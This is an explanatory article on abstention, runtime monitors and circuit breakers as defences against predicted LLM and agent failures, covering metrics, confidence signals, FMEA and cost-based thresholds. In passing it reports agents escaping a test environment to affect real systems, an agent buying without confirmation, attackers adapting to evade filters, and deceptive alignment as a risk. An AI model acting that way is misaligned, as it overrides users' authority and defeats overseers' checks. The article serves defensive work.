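# Circuit breakers, runtime monitors and abstention as defences against predicted AI failures

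## What the three defences do and how their effect is measured

Abstention, runtime monitoring and circuit breakers are ways of acting on a prediction that an AI system is about to fail. A system abstains when it declines to answer a question or take an action. A runtime monitor is a process that watches the system while it works and can raise an alarm. A circuit breaker interrupts the system or cuts it off from a service it uses. Recent work on all three mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are LLMs that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

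The idea of letting a program decline hard cases is older than LLMs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to neural networks. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the classifier rejects as many cases as it must to stay under that rate with high probability. LLM agents have more to decline than a photo classifier, whose only possible mistake is a wrong label. An agent with access to a bank account can pay the wrong person or help a thief.

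### A prediction, a threshold and an action

Each of these defences combines a prediction of failure with a threshold and an action. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the simplest version, which is for abstention. A scoring function s gives each case x a confidence s(x) between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a threshold τ. The system answers if s(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Monitors usually reverse the score, so that a high number means danger and the alarm goes off above the threshold.

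Some systems get the score by asking the model to rate its confidence. Others use an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether the first one will succeed on each case. Others use an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numerical states (its activations) as input instead of its text.

The system's operator sets the threshold. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer networks, treats it as a parameter to calibrate for each deployment rather than a constant supplied by the LLM. The best setting depends on how much harm an error does compared with an unanswered case. At the threshold, the agent may stop, hand the case to a person or undo what it has done. These actions have very different consequences, even when the same prediction triggers them.

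*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selective answering, where a threshold outside the model determines whether an answer goes out, from abstention training, where the model learns when to decline and there is no visible threshold. An operator can adjust an outside threshold at will, but changing how often an abstention-trained model answers generally requires retraining it.

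### The defences at work on one assistant

An AI assistant in the accounts department of a small firm might answer staff questions about invoices and tax, and also send payments. Agents have already spent money without permission. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a purchase that OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made without the user's confirmation.

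An employee asks the assistant whether the firm can reclaim tax on a client dinner abroad. The assistant drafts an answer, but the draft scores 0.55, below the threshold of 0.8. The employee doesn't see the draft, and the question goes to the firm's accountant instead, a step called deferral. This kind of abstention acts before an answer reaches anyone. It takes one question and one draft as input, though some versions use only the question.

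Next the employee tells the assistant to pay the March invoices. The assistant opens the mailbox, finds an invoice, reads an email with new bank details for the supplier, updates the supplier's record and prepares a transfer of €18,000. This sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory. Checking each step in isolation could miss the problem, because no single step proves that something is wrong and suppliers do change banks. A runtime monitor reads the trajectory so far, and its risk score might rise sharply when a new account number and a large transfer appear together. If the alarm comes before the money leaves, the monitor is proactive. An earlier alarm leaves more time to act but is based on less evidence. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor of this kind, a second model that predicts failure partway through a task and then either undoes the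 agent's last action or adds a warning to what the agent reads.

"Circuit breaker" refers to two quite different devices, both named after the electrical switch that cuts the current before the wiring overheats.

One defence, the model-level circuit breaker, changes the model itself. Suppose somebody with a stolen login asks the assistant for a forged invoice, in wording that gets past the model's refusal training, and the model begins to write. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use a technique they call representation rerouting to train models so that the internal states behind harmful text lead to incoherent output or a refusal. The circuit breaker acts while the model is writing, and because it works on activations, it does not depend on recognising the wording of the request. It has no separate alarm or adjustable threshold;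 the training examples determine what triggers it. A probe that only reads activations and passes its score to a stopping rule is better classed as a runtime monitor, although Zou and colleagues' own description of circuit-breaking includes monitoring.

The other device, the software circuit breaker, sits outside the model. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article for programmers, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making the pattern popular. A wrapper around calls to a service counts failures and blocks all further calls once they reach a set limit. Such a breaker could cut the assistant off from the payment service after five rejected transfers, or once the day's total passes €20,000. It works from counts and sums and does not need to read the conversation. It therefore relies on a crude prediction, that a service which has just failed five times will fail again. *Persistent Billable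 State* (2026), on attacks that run up an agent's bill, describes a breaker on total spending that stops later calls but cannot take back the one that crossed the limit. In the accounts department, the €18,000 transfer to the wrong account would go through if it were the first of the day, because it is below the €20,000 limit.

### Honest errors and harmful compliance

A wrong answer about the client dinner is an honest error, because the system fails at a legitimate task. Forging the invoice is harmful compliance, because the system carries out a request it should refuse. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction and measure only failures on legitimate tasks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue for a definition of failure that includes unauthorised actions and policy violations as well as incorrect outcomes. They also count a justified abstention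 as a success.

The payment to the new account falls in between. The employee's request was legitimate and the assistant trusted a bad email, but a fraudster may have written that email to cause this payment. For measurement, whether a fraudster was involved matters more than how the case is labelled.

Nobody chooses honest errors to defeat a defence, so a monitor that caught 90% of them last month should catch roughly 90% next month, as long as the cases stay similar. A difference between the cases a defence was tuned on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. An adversary causes this shift on purpose, by rephrasing an attack each time it fails. Zou and colleagues remark that one older defence, a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, works only against attackers who do not adapt to it. A catch rate on a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak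 evidence of how many new ones a defence will catch.

The usual measure here is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed. A low rate can be misleading because an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than that.

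### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions and would get 100 of them wrong if it answered everything. With its threshold in place it abstains on 170. Of those, 80 would have been wrong and 90 would have been right. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases = 830 ÷ 1,000 = 83%

selective risk = errors among the cases answered ÷ cases answered = 20 ÷ 830 ≈ 2.4%

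The abstention rate is the remaining 17% of cases. Selective risk can weigh some errors more heavily than others. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it with a general loss function, so a misdirected payment could count for far more than a wrong answer about opening hours.

The two numbers need to be read together. Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) without improving any decision. If the assistant had dropped 170 questions at random, it would have given about 83 wrong answers instead of 100, but its selective risk would still be 10%. They also compare two imaginary models, a cautious one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model has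 the lower hallucination rate and the bolder one has more right answers overall. These figures don't show which is better at abstaining, because the bolder model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. A fair comparison therefore has to hold coverage fixed.

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves across its range. Random abstention, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline for a system that identifies molecules, gives a flat line at the overall error rate. With a useful score, selective risk falls as coverage falls. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes AURC as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage.

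If a system's five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the selective risk is 0 after each of the first two answers, then 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The AURC is the average of these five values, about 0.20. If both wrong answers came last, it would be 0.13. AURC cannot reach zero for a system that makes any errors, however well it ranks its answers, so it reflects both the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the ranking. Someone who can tolerate a 2% error rate may care less about AURC than about the coverage available at that risk.

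### Recall, false alarms and precision

For monitors and for screening requests, a two-by-two table is more convenient. These are the same 1,000 cases, with "flagged" in place of "abstained":

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 80 | 20 |
| Would have succeeded | 90 | 810 |

For example, a defence might flag 80 of 100 failures and 90 of 900 harmless cases. Its recall, the share of failures that it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, is 80 ÷ 170, or about 47%.

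Precision depends heavily on how common failure is. Suppose only 10 payments in 1,000 would go wrong, with recall and false-alarm rate unchanged. The monitor then flags 8 bad payments and 99 good ones, and precision drops to about 7%. An employee who has to review about 13 alarms to find one real problem may well stop reading them.

When the failures are harmful requests, a false alarm is an over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in LLMs, defines attack success rate as one minus recall. That works if every harmful request the defence lets through yields harmful output, but the model may still refuse or give a useless reply.

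The meaning of "abstention rate" also varies between papers. Wen and colleagues use it for the share of all queries that a model declines. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for recall, the share of queries requiring abstention that the model declines. The accounts assistant's abstention rate is 17% under the first definition and 80% under the second.

### Calibration, AUROC and errors prevented

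A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 80% of answers given 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, evaluators sort cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Calibration makes a threshold easy to interpret, because answering only when the score is at least 0.8 then keeps the error rate among answered cases at or below 20%.

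A well-calibrated score does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones, as Luo and colleagues stress. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives 51% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated.

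AUROC measures how well the score separates failures from successes. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUROC depends only on how such pairs are ranked, it is unaffected by where the threshold lies or how rare failures are. The two streams of payments above could have the same AUROC, even though precision is 47% in one and 7% in the other.

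A high AUROC may also reflect the difficulty of the task rather than how the current run is going. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, construct a toy world with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, in which a coding agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones. A score based only on whether the task is hard reaches an AUROC of 0.90, but does no better than chance at telling apart a successful and a failed run of the same task. Retrying after an alarm would rarely help, because the alarms fall on hard tasks, where a second try works one time in ten. The score misses the failures on easy tasks, where a retry would work nine times in ten. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how well a monitor separates successes from failures when both come from the same model on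 the same task.

A monitor's effect also depends on the action that follows a flag. Vasudev and colleagues compare recoveries, tasks that would have failed but succeed after an intervention, with disruptions, tasks that would have succeeded but fail because of it. Suppose the monitor in the table interrupts all 170 flagged tasks, rescues 20 of the 80 bad ones and derails 30 of the 90 good ones. Ten more tasks then fail than with no monitor, although the AUROC is unchanged. The effect is easier to calculate if the action is simply to block a payment. A timely alarm then prevents the bad transfer whether or not anyone can repair the task, but the monitor also holds up 90 good payments.

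## Predicting which cases an AI system will get wrong

The people who run an AI system can predict its failures in two ways. Before the system goes into use, they can list the kinds of failure they expect and decide which defence to use against each and where it belongs. Once the system is running, they can estimate the chance that it will get the next case wrong, which gives the defence a score to act on.

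### Listing kinds of failure in advance

Engineers used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) long before they applied it to AI. They go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and what could detect or prevent it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts this with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes.

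Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels. The table applies these levels to the accounts assistant and uses controls from their list.

| Level | A failure of the accounts assistant | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model gives a wrong tax rate | Calibration, checking of sources |
| Operational loop | The assistant skips a check and retries a rejected transfer without limit | Validators, rollback, escalation to a person |
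| Agent's conduct | It pays a supplier without the authority to do so | Minimal permissions, approval rules outside the model |
| Network and governance | A second copy of the model reviews the payment and makes the same mistake | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

One incident can involve several levels. In an example from Pan and colleagues, AI agents in cybersecurity evaluations found a way out of the test environment, kept going past the intended boundary and affected real systems, and nobody was watching the test closely enough. Reliability calculations for the last row of the table can be wrong if they assume that checkers fail independently. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of bad payments, together they miss 1%, but two copies of one model tend to fail on the same cases and may miss almost 10%.

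Engineers often rank the failures on the list by scoring each for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplying the three scores. On scales of 1 to 10, a payment to a fraudster's account might score 3 × 9 × 8 = 216 and a wrong tax answer 8 × 4 × 7 = 224. A colleague who thinks the fraud is slightly more common and harder to detect might score it 5 × 9 × 9 = 405, well above the tax answer. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) warns that the three scores are often subjective and that their product can vary widely. The problem is worse for failures that nobody has yet observed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* considers deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero"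 and the chance of detection as extremely low. Those ratings are a reason to take precautions, but no data supports a more exact number.

A team can use FMEA to identify wrong tax answers as a problem worth defending against, but not to predict which tax questions the assistant will get wrong.

### Five ways to score a single case

People are poor at predicting which questions an AI system will get wrong. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecasting game in which people barely beat chance at guessing whether GPT-4 would answer particular questions correctly. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that a program can compute.

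**Token probabilities.** A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice programs add the logarithms instead, which avoids very small numbers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, uses two versions of this score for multiple-choice questions. The summed score of an answer a with tokens t₁ to t_L, given question q, is

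s_sum(a) = log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(t_L | q, t₁, …, t_{L−1})

and the averaged score is s_sum(a) ÷ L. The program computes a score for every option, takes the exponential of each and divides by their total, so that the options' shares add up to 1. The option with the largest share becomes the answer and its share becomes the confidence.

The choice between sum and average can change the answer. Suppose option A is a single token with probability 0.5, and option B has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The product for B is 0.486, so A has the slightly higher summed score, with a confidence of 0.51. The geometric mean of B's token probabilities is 0.79, so B has the higher averaged score, with a confidence of 0.61. Averaging removes the penalty on long answers, but a few predictable tokens at the end of an answer can then hide a low probability on the token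 that mattered.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** In free text, a model can spread its probability over many wordings of one answer, which makes it look unsure when it is only unsure how to phrase things. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning instead. The program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that judges whether each of two answers implies the other. Finally it computes

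H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers, or of their total probability, that falls in group c.

Suppose the accounts assistant answers the question about the client dinner ten times. Six answers say that the firm can reclaim the tax, three say that it can't and one says that it can reclaim part. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.90. If all ten answers had the same meaning but different wording, H would be 0, while an entropy computed on the exact wording would be 2.30, its maximum. The method misses errors that the model makes every time. A model that has learned an outdated tax rule may repeat it in all ten answers, and H will then be 0.

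**The model's check of its own answer.** A program can show the model its proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability that the model's next token is "True". Phalod adds up the probabilities of common variants, such as "True" and "TRUE", does the same for "False", and divides the total for "True" by the sum of both totals. If the totals are 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False", the confidence is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. If an operator cannot see token probabilities, the model can state its confidence as a percentage, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded.

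**Probes on activations.** An activation probe starts from the vector of numbers h that one layer of the model produces, often at the last token of the question. To train it, engineers run the model on questions with known answers, store h for each and label it according to whether the model got the question right. They then fit a weight for each number in the vector. For a new question the probe computes

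p(right) = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The calculation is tiny compared with running the model, and it can happen before the model writes anything. A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy, as Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, which removes the need to generate ten answers each time. Other probes look for harmful content instead of likely error.

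An assessor is trained on past cases, each labelled with whether the system succeeded. It learns which features of a case go with failure and gives each new case a probability of success. The simplest kind uses only the text of the question, so it works with a model whose internals are private, and it can reject a question before the model runs. An earlier experiment that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite used a small language model to predict a larger one's failures and almost halved the errors on some tasks.

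In a 2024 comparison by Pawitan and Holmes, cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, different ways of extracting a model's confidence correlated poorly with one another and only partly indicated whether the answer was right.

### How much of a test an assessor can make safe

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for assessors that scores each one together with the model whose failures it predicts. Scoring only the assessors would rank a useless model first, because a model that fails every question is perfectly predictable. A model's accuracy alone doesn't show how many questions an operator can let it answer within a given error limit. In a hypothetical example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, system A gets 66% of questions right and system B gets 50%, but B's assessor is much better at predicting which answers will be right. Under strict error limits, an operator can therefore let B answer more questions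 than A.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare model–assessor pairs using an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the model's accuracy on the questions it answers against the share that the assessor rejects. A risk–coverage curve presents the same information as the error rate against the share answered. They use the accuracy-rejection curve to find the "predictably valid region", the largest share of questions that the model can answer while its accuracy stays above a chosen level, such as 90%.

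Pacchiardi and colleagues studied 41 LLMs, including three versions of GPT-4o, using records of each model's right and wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They turned the text of each question into numbers in four ways and trained three kinds of classifier on each, which made 12 assessors per model and 492 model-assessor pairs in all. None of the assessors took the model's answers or activations as input.

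Most of the predictors were weak. Their AUROCs clustered around 0.5, which is chance level, and only a few came near 0.7. At a required accuracy of 80%, the best pairs could still answer a good share of the questions. That share fell drastically at 90%, fell further at 95%, and was almost zero above that.

The models account for much of the good result at 80% accuracy. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly with no assessor, so it needed only a little help to reach 80%. With that model, a perfect assessor would reject only wrong answers and leave a region of 94% of the questions (0.75 ÷ 0.80). The region would still be 83% at 90% accuracy and 79% at 95%. The actual region therefore shrinks so much at stricter levels because the assessors can't find the failures, and a somewhat better model would not fix that. The ranking of the model-assessor pairs also changed between levels,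 so an operator who needs 95% accuracy can't choose a pair from its results at 80%.

The best pair at the 80% level was a version of GPT-4o with a simple assessor. Its mistakes suggest that the assessor had mostly learned to recognise long, technical questions. Where the assessor was most confident but GPT-4o was wrong, the questions were short and often looked straightforward. Where it was most doubtful but GPT-4o was right, they were very long, and many came from law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the assessor's estimates as reasonable and attribute the failures to GPT-4o. Even so, such an assessor won't help much with the short tax questions that the accounts assistant receives.

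Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the assessors, still trained on MMLU-Pro, to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult reasoning problems. The regions were smaller, different pairs performed best, and calibration worsened most. The regions may have shrunk partly because results on BIG-Bench Hard were missing for all three versions of GPT-4o, including the most accurate model in the first test. But the assessors' AUROCs also fell, and the missing models are a less likely explanation for that.

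All these assessors were simple baselines that saw only the question's text, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that a question's wording gives little indication of whether a model will get it right, but an assessor with better information might do better.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

One way to give an assessor better information is to describe what a question requires instead of how it is worded. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) does this with a method called ADeLe. An LLM, GPT-4o, rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on written scales for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and volume of work. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the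 predictions of many decision trees. It learns from these 19 scores which questions a given LLM gets right.

The demands can also explain a failure. In Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that compares ability with demand directly, computing σ(ability − demand) for each scale. A model with ability 4 in logical reasoning gets 0.88 on a question that demands level 2 and 0.27 on one that demands level 5. The formula then combines the values for all scales into one prediction, using a type of average that gives extra weight to low values because a single missing ability can make an answer wrong. Its best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76 without a trained assessor, but its calibration was poor.

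The trained assessors did better. Zhou and colleagues tested them on 15 LLMs and over 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, under three conditions: new questions of familiar kinds, tasks left out of training, and whole benchmarks left out. The table gives the average AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

| What the assessor used | Familiar kinds | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
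| All 19 scores, one assessor for all LLMs | 0.838 (0.020) | 0.812 (0.029) | 0.735 (0.049) |
| The six most informative scores | 0.811 (0.012) | 0.784 (0.031) | 0.742 (0.056) |
| Only how atypical, long and hard to guess the question is | 0.742 (0.006) | 0.701 (0.045) | 0.644 (0.089) |

These figures are well above most of PredictaBoard's, but the two studies used different questions and models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the method alone. The figures still drop on unfamiliar benchmarks, most steeply for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the assessor with all 19 scores fell from 0.85 on familiar kinds of question to 0.67 on new benchmarks. The test itself also calls for caution, because the three features in the bottom row, which have little to do with any particular ability, already give an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar questions. This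 is partly because the benchmarks contain many multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by luck. There are fewer lucky guesses to predict when an assistant answers open questions.

Microsoft reports that the method predicts success on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The number looks like an AUROC, which measures how well the assessor ranks questions, not the percentage it predicts correctly. In the study's supplement, the AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.881 on familiar kinds of question. On new benchmarks, it was about 0.80.

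### When a model's check of its own answer helps

A self-check requires a second pass through the model, so it is worth running only if it predicts errors better than the token probabilities from the first pass. Phalod tested this comparison on five small open models, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers hard school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

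The gains were clearest for Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ARC-Challenge. In the table, coverage at 10% error is the largest share of questions the model could answer while getting at most 10% of those answers wrong.

| Qwen-7B | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Challenge** | | | | |
| Averaged token score | 0.555 | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.009 |
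| Self-check | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.463 |
| Summed token score | 0.753 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.334 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Averaged token score | 0.593 | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.004 |
| Self-check | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.003 |
| Summed token score | 0.742 | 0.375 | 0.257 | 0.118 |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check did much better than the averaged score, but the averaged score was a very weak baseline. Using the averaged score to drop the least confident fifth of Qwen-7B's answers reduced the error rate only from 0.398 to 0.369, while using the self-check to drop the same share reduced it to 0.271. The self-check also raised coverage at 10% error from under 1% of questions to 46%.

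The summed score is the harder comparison for the self-check, and it needs no second pass. On ARC-Challenge, the summed score had the lower error at 80% coverage, but the self-check did better at 50% coverage and at the 10% error limit. On TruthfulQA, the summed score did better on every measure in the table. At a 10% error limit, the model could answer 12% of the questions using the summed score and almost none using the self-check.

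In this comparison, the self-check judged answers picked by the averaged score, whereas the summed score picked its own. Some of the summed score's advantage may therefore come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates. Phalod did not run the self-check on the summed score's answers, the combination an operator would most want to try.

In smaller or differently trained models, the self-check sometimes made errors harder to predict. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 with the averaged score to 0.363 with the self-check. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to give its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. The self-check also lowered the AUROC on both sets of questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the size of Qwen-7B and was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, rewording one sentence of the prompt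 raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning but not a false statement that reads fluently. This would fit the results, since a model that has learned a misconception will probably confirm it when asked. However, the two sets of questions differ in many other ways, and Phalod presents the idea as an interpretation. All five models are far smaller than today's leading systems, and multiple choice is an easy setting for a self-check. The numbers therefore can't be assumed to hold for a current model writing free text, but the study is still a reason to compare any self-check with the summed score before adopting it.

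### Repairing overconfidence with temperature scaling

A score can rank answers well and still give misleading probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's self-check had by far the best AUROC, but its confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 17 for the averaged score. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that confidence signals get worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that uses people's ratings to shape a chatbot's answers.

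Temperature scaling is a simple repair. Before a model turns its raw scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities, the program divides them all by one number, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three options have raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top option gets a probability of 0.94, and at a temperature of 2 it gets 0.74. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident on every case, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

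To find the temperature T, engineers take questions with known answers that the model did not train on, and choose the value that minimises the average penalty, −log p(right answer). The penalty is 0.1 when the right answer had a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when the probability was 0.01. If a model is often confidently wrong, the many large penalties push T upwards. Phalod fitted a temperature for each model and question set, using a fifth of the examples.

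Scaling confidence scores changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. The accounts assistant, with its threshold of 0.8, sends out an answer with a confidence of 0.94, but if scaling lowers that score to 0.74, the answer goes to the accountant instead. Coverage will therefore fall if the operator scales the scores without adjusting the threshold.

Temperature scaling does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For a score with two outcomes, such as "True" and "False", it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. With more options the ranking can shift slightly, and in Phalod's tests the AUROC of Qwen-7B's averaged score fell from 0.555 to 0.550 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.593 to 0.576 on TruthfulQA. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is too confident about tax and too cautious about invoices. The temperature is fitted to a particular set of questions, so the overconfidence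 can return when the questions change.

### Choosing a signal

The choice of prediction method often depends on what the operator can see of the model. Many companies use a model through its provider's API, which may return token probabilities but rarely returns activations.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per case | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output | Almost none | Long free-text answers with many possible wordings |
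| Semantic entropy | Answers only | Several more answers, plus comparing them | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Self-check | Probabilities, or a stated percentage | One more short pass | Misconceptions, changes of prompt |
| Activation probe | Activations, labelled past cases | Almost none | Kinds of case missing from its training |
| Assessor | Labelled past cases | Small; saves a model run on each rejected case | Kinds of case missing from its training |

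Where token probabilities are available, they are the sensible starting point, because they require no extra computation and Phalod's summed score was hard to beat. A signal that needs more computation should be used only if it has been shown to lower the error at the coverage the operator needs. Semantic entropy suits free-text answers when a mistake would be serious enough to justify nine extra runs of the model. An assessor suits a high volume of similar questions with a long record of results. It can also be used alongside the other signals, to reject questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly before the model runs.

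Signals with trained parts, such as an assessor, a probe or a fitted temperature, are the most suspect if the mix of cases is likely to change, because they were fitted to old cases. Semantic entropy has nothing to retrain, but its threshold can still go out of date. To estimate in advance how much worse a trained signal will perform, an operator can leave a whole category out of the training data and test on it, as Zhou and colleagues did with entire benchmarks. For the accounts assistant, the operator could train an assessor on domestic tax questions and test it on foreign ones. If the AUROC drops close to 0.5, the assessor's score can't be used to decide which foreign tax questions to answer, so they should all go to the accountant until there are enough labelled examples to retrain the assessor.

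The test also needs enough failures to be informative. If the assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, 200 labelled cases contain about 10 errors, and a signal that catches 8 of them is hard to distinguish from one that catches 6. With 2,000 cases, there are about 100 errors. These scores all apply to single answers, and an agent that works through many steps needs a score that is updated at each step.

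## Setting the threshold between answering and abstaining

The accounts assistant's threshold of 0.8 has been arbitrary so far. Whether it is good depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to set this threshold comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), Chow looked for the decisions that minimise the expected loss from such a machine's mistakes. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he described the best rule for rejecting characters and the general relation between errors and rejections.

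Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If r(x) is the probability that the answer to case x is wrong, then

expected cost of answering = r(x) × 1 + (1 − r(x)) × 0 = r(x)

cost of abstaining = c

The system should therefore answer when r(x) < c and abstain when r(x) > c. If the two are equal, the choice makes no difference. The loss on each case doesn't depend on the decisions made about the others, so applying the rule case by case also gives the lowest total loss. With a calibrated confidence score s(x) = 1 − r(x), the threshold is τ = 1 − c.

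The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of a wrong answer. If correcting a wrong tax answer costs the firm €100 and the accountant charges €20 per question, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. If the accountant charged €100 or more, the assistant should never abstain.

Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, note that the cost of rejection can depend on the case and on the proposed output. For example, a fraudulent transfer might cost the firm €18,000, while holding a payment until someone phones the supplier might cost €36. The assistant should then hold any such payment if the chance of fraud is above 0.2% (€36/€18,000). A threshold of 0.8 would be far too lax in this case.

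Mistakes on the same question can also differ in cost. The general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* is to give the answer with the lowest expected loss, unless that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the firm can reclaim the tax on the client dinner. Claiming it wrongly leads to a €300 penalty, and failing to claim it when the firm could loses €40. The expected cost is 0.2 × €300 = €60 for answering "yes" and 0.8 × €40 = €32 for answering "no". Abstaining is better than either because the accountant costs only €20. If no accountant were available, "no" would be the better answer even though it is probably wrong.

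### The rule applied to 1,000 questions

Suppose the firm has 1,000 past questions with known answers and sorts them into five bands by the assistant's confidence. The last three columns of the table show the results if the assistant answers every question in that band and the bands above it. The total cost is the number of errors plus 0.2 for each unanswered question.

| Band | Questions | Errors | Error rate in the band | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
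|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 400 | 12 | 3% | 40% | 3.0% | 132 |
| Second | 200 | 28 | 14% | 60% | 6.7% | 120 |
| Third | 200 | 60 | 30% | 80% | 12.5% | 140 |
| Fourth | 120 | 60 | 50% | 92% | 17.4% | 176 |
| Lowest confidence | 80 | 60 | 75% | 100% | 22.0% | 220 |

With c = 0.2, the assistant should answer the top two bands, where the error rate is below 20%. The total penalty is then 120, compared with 220 for answering everything. Abstaining on the other 400 questions withholds 220 right answers and avoids 180 errors, which lowers the total because each error counts five times as much as an abstention.

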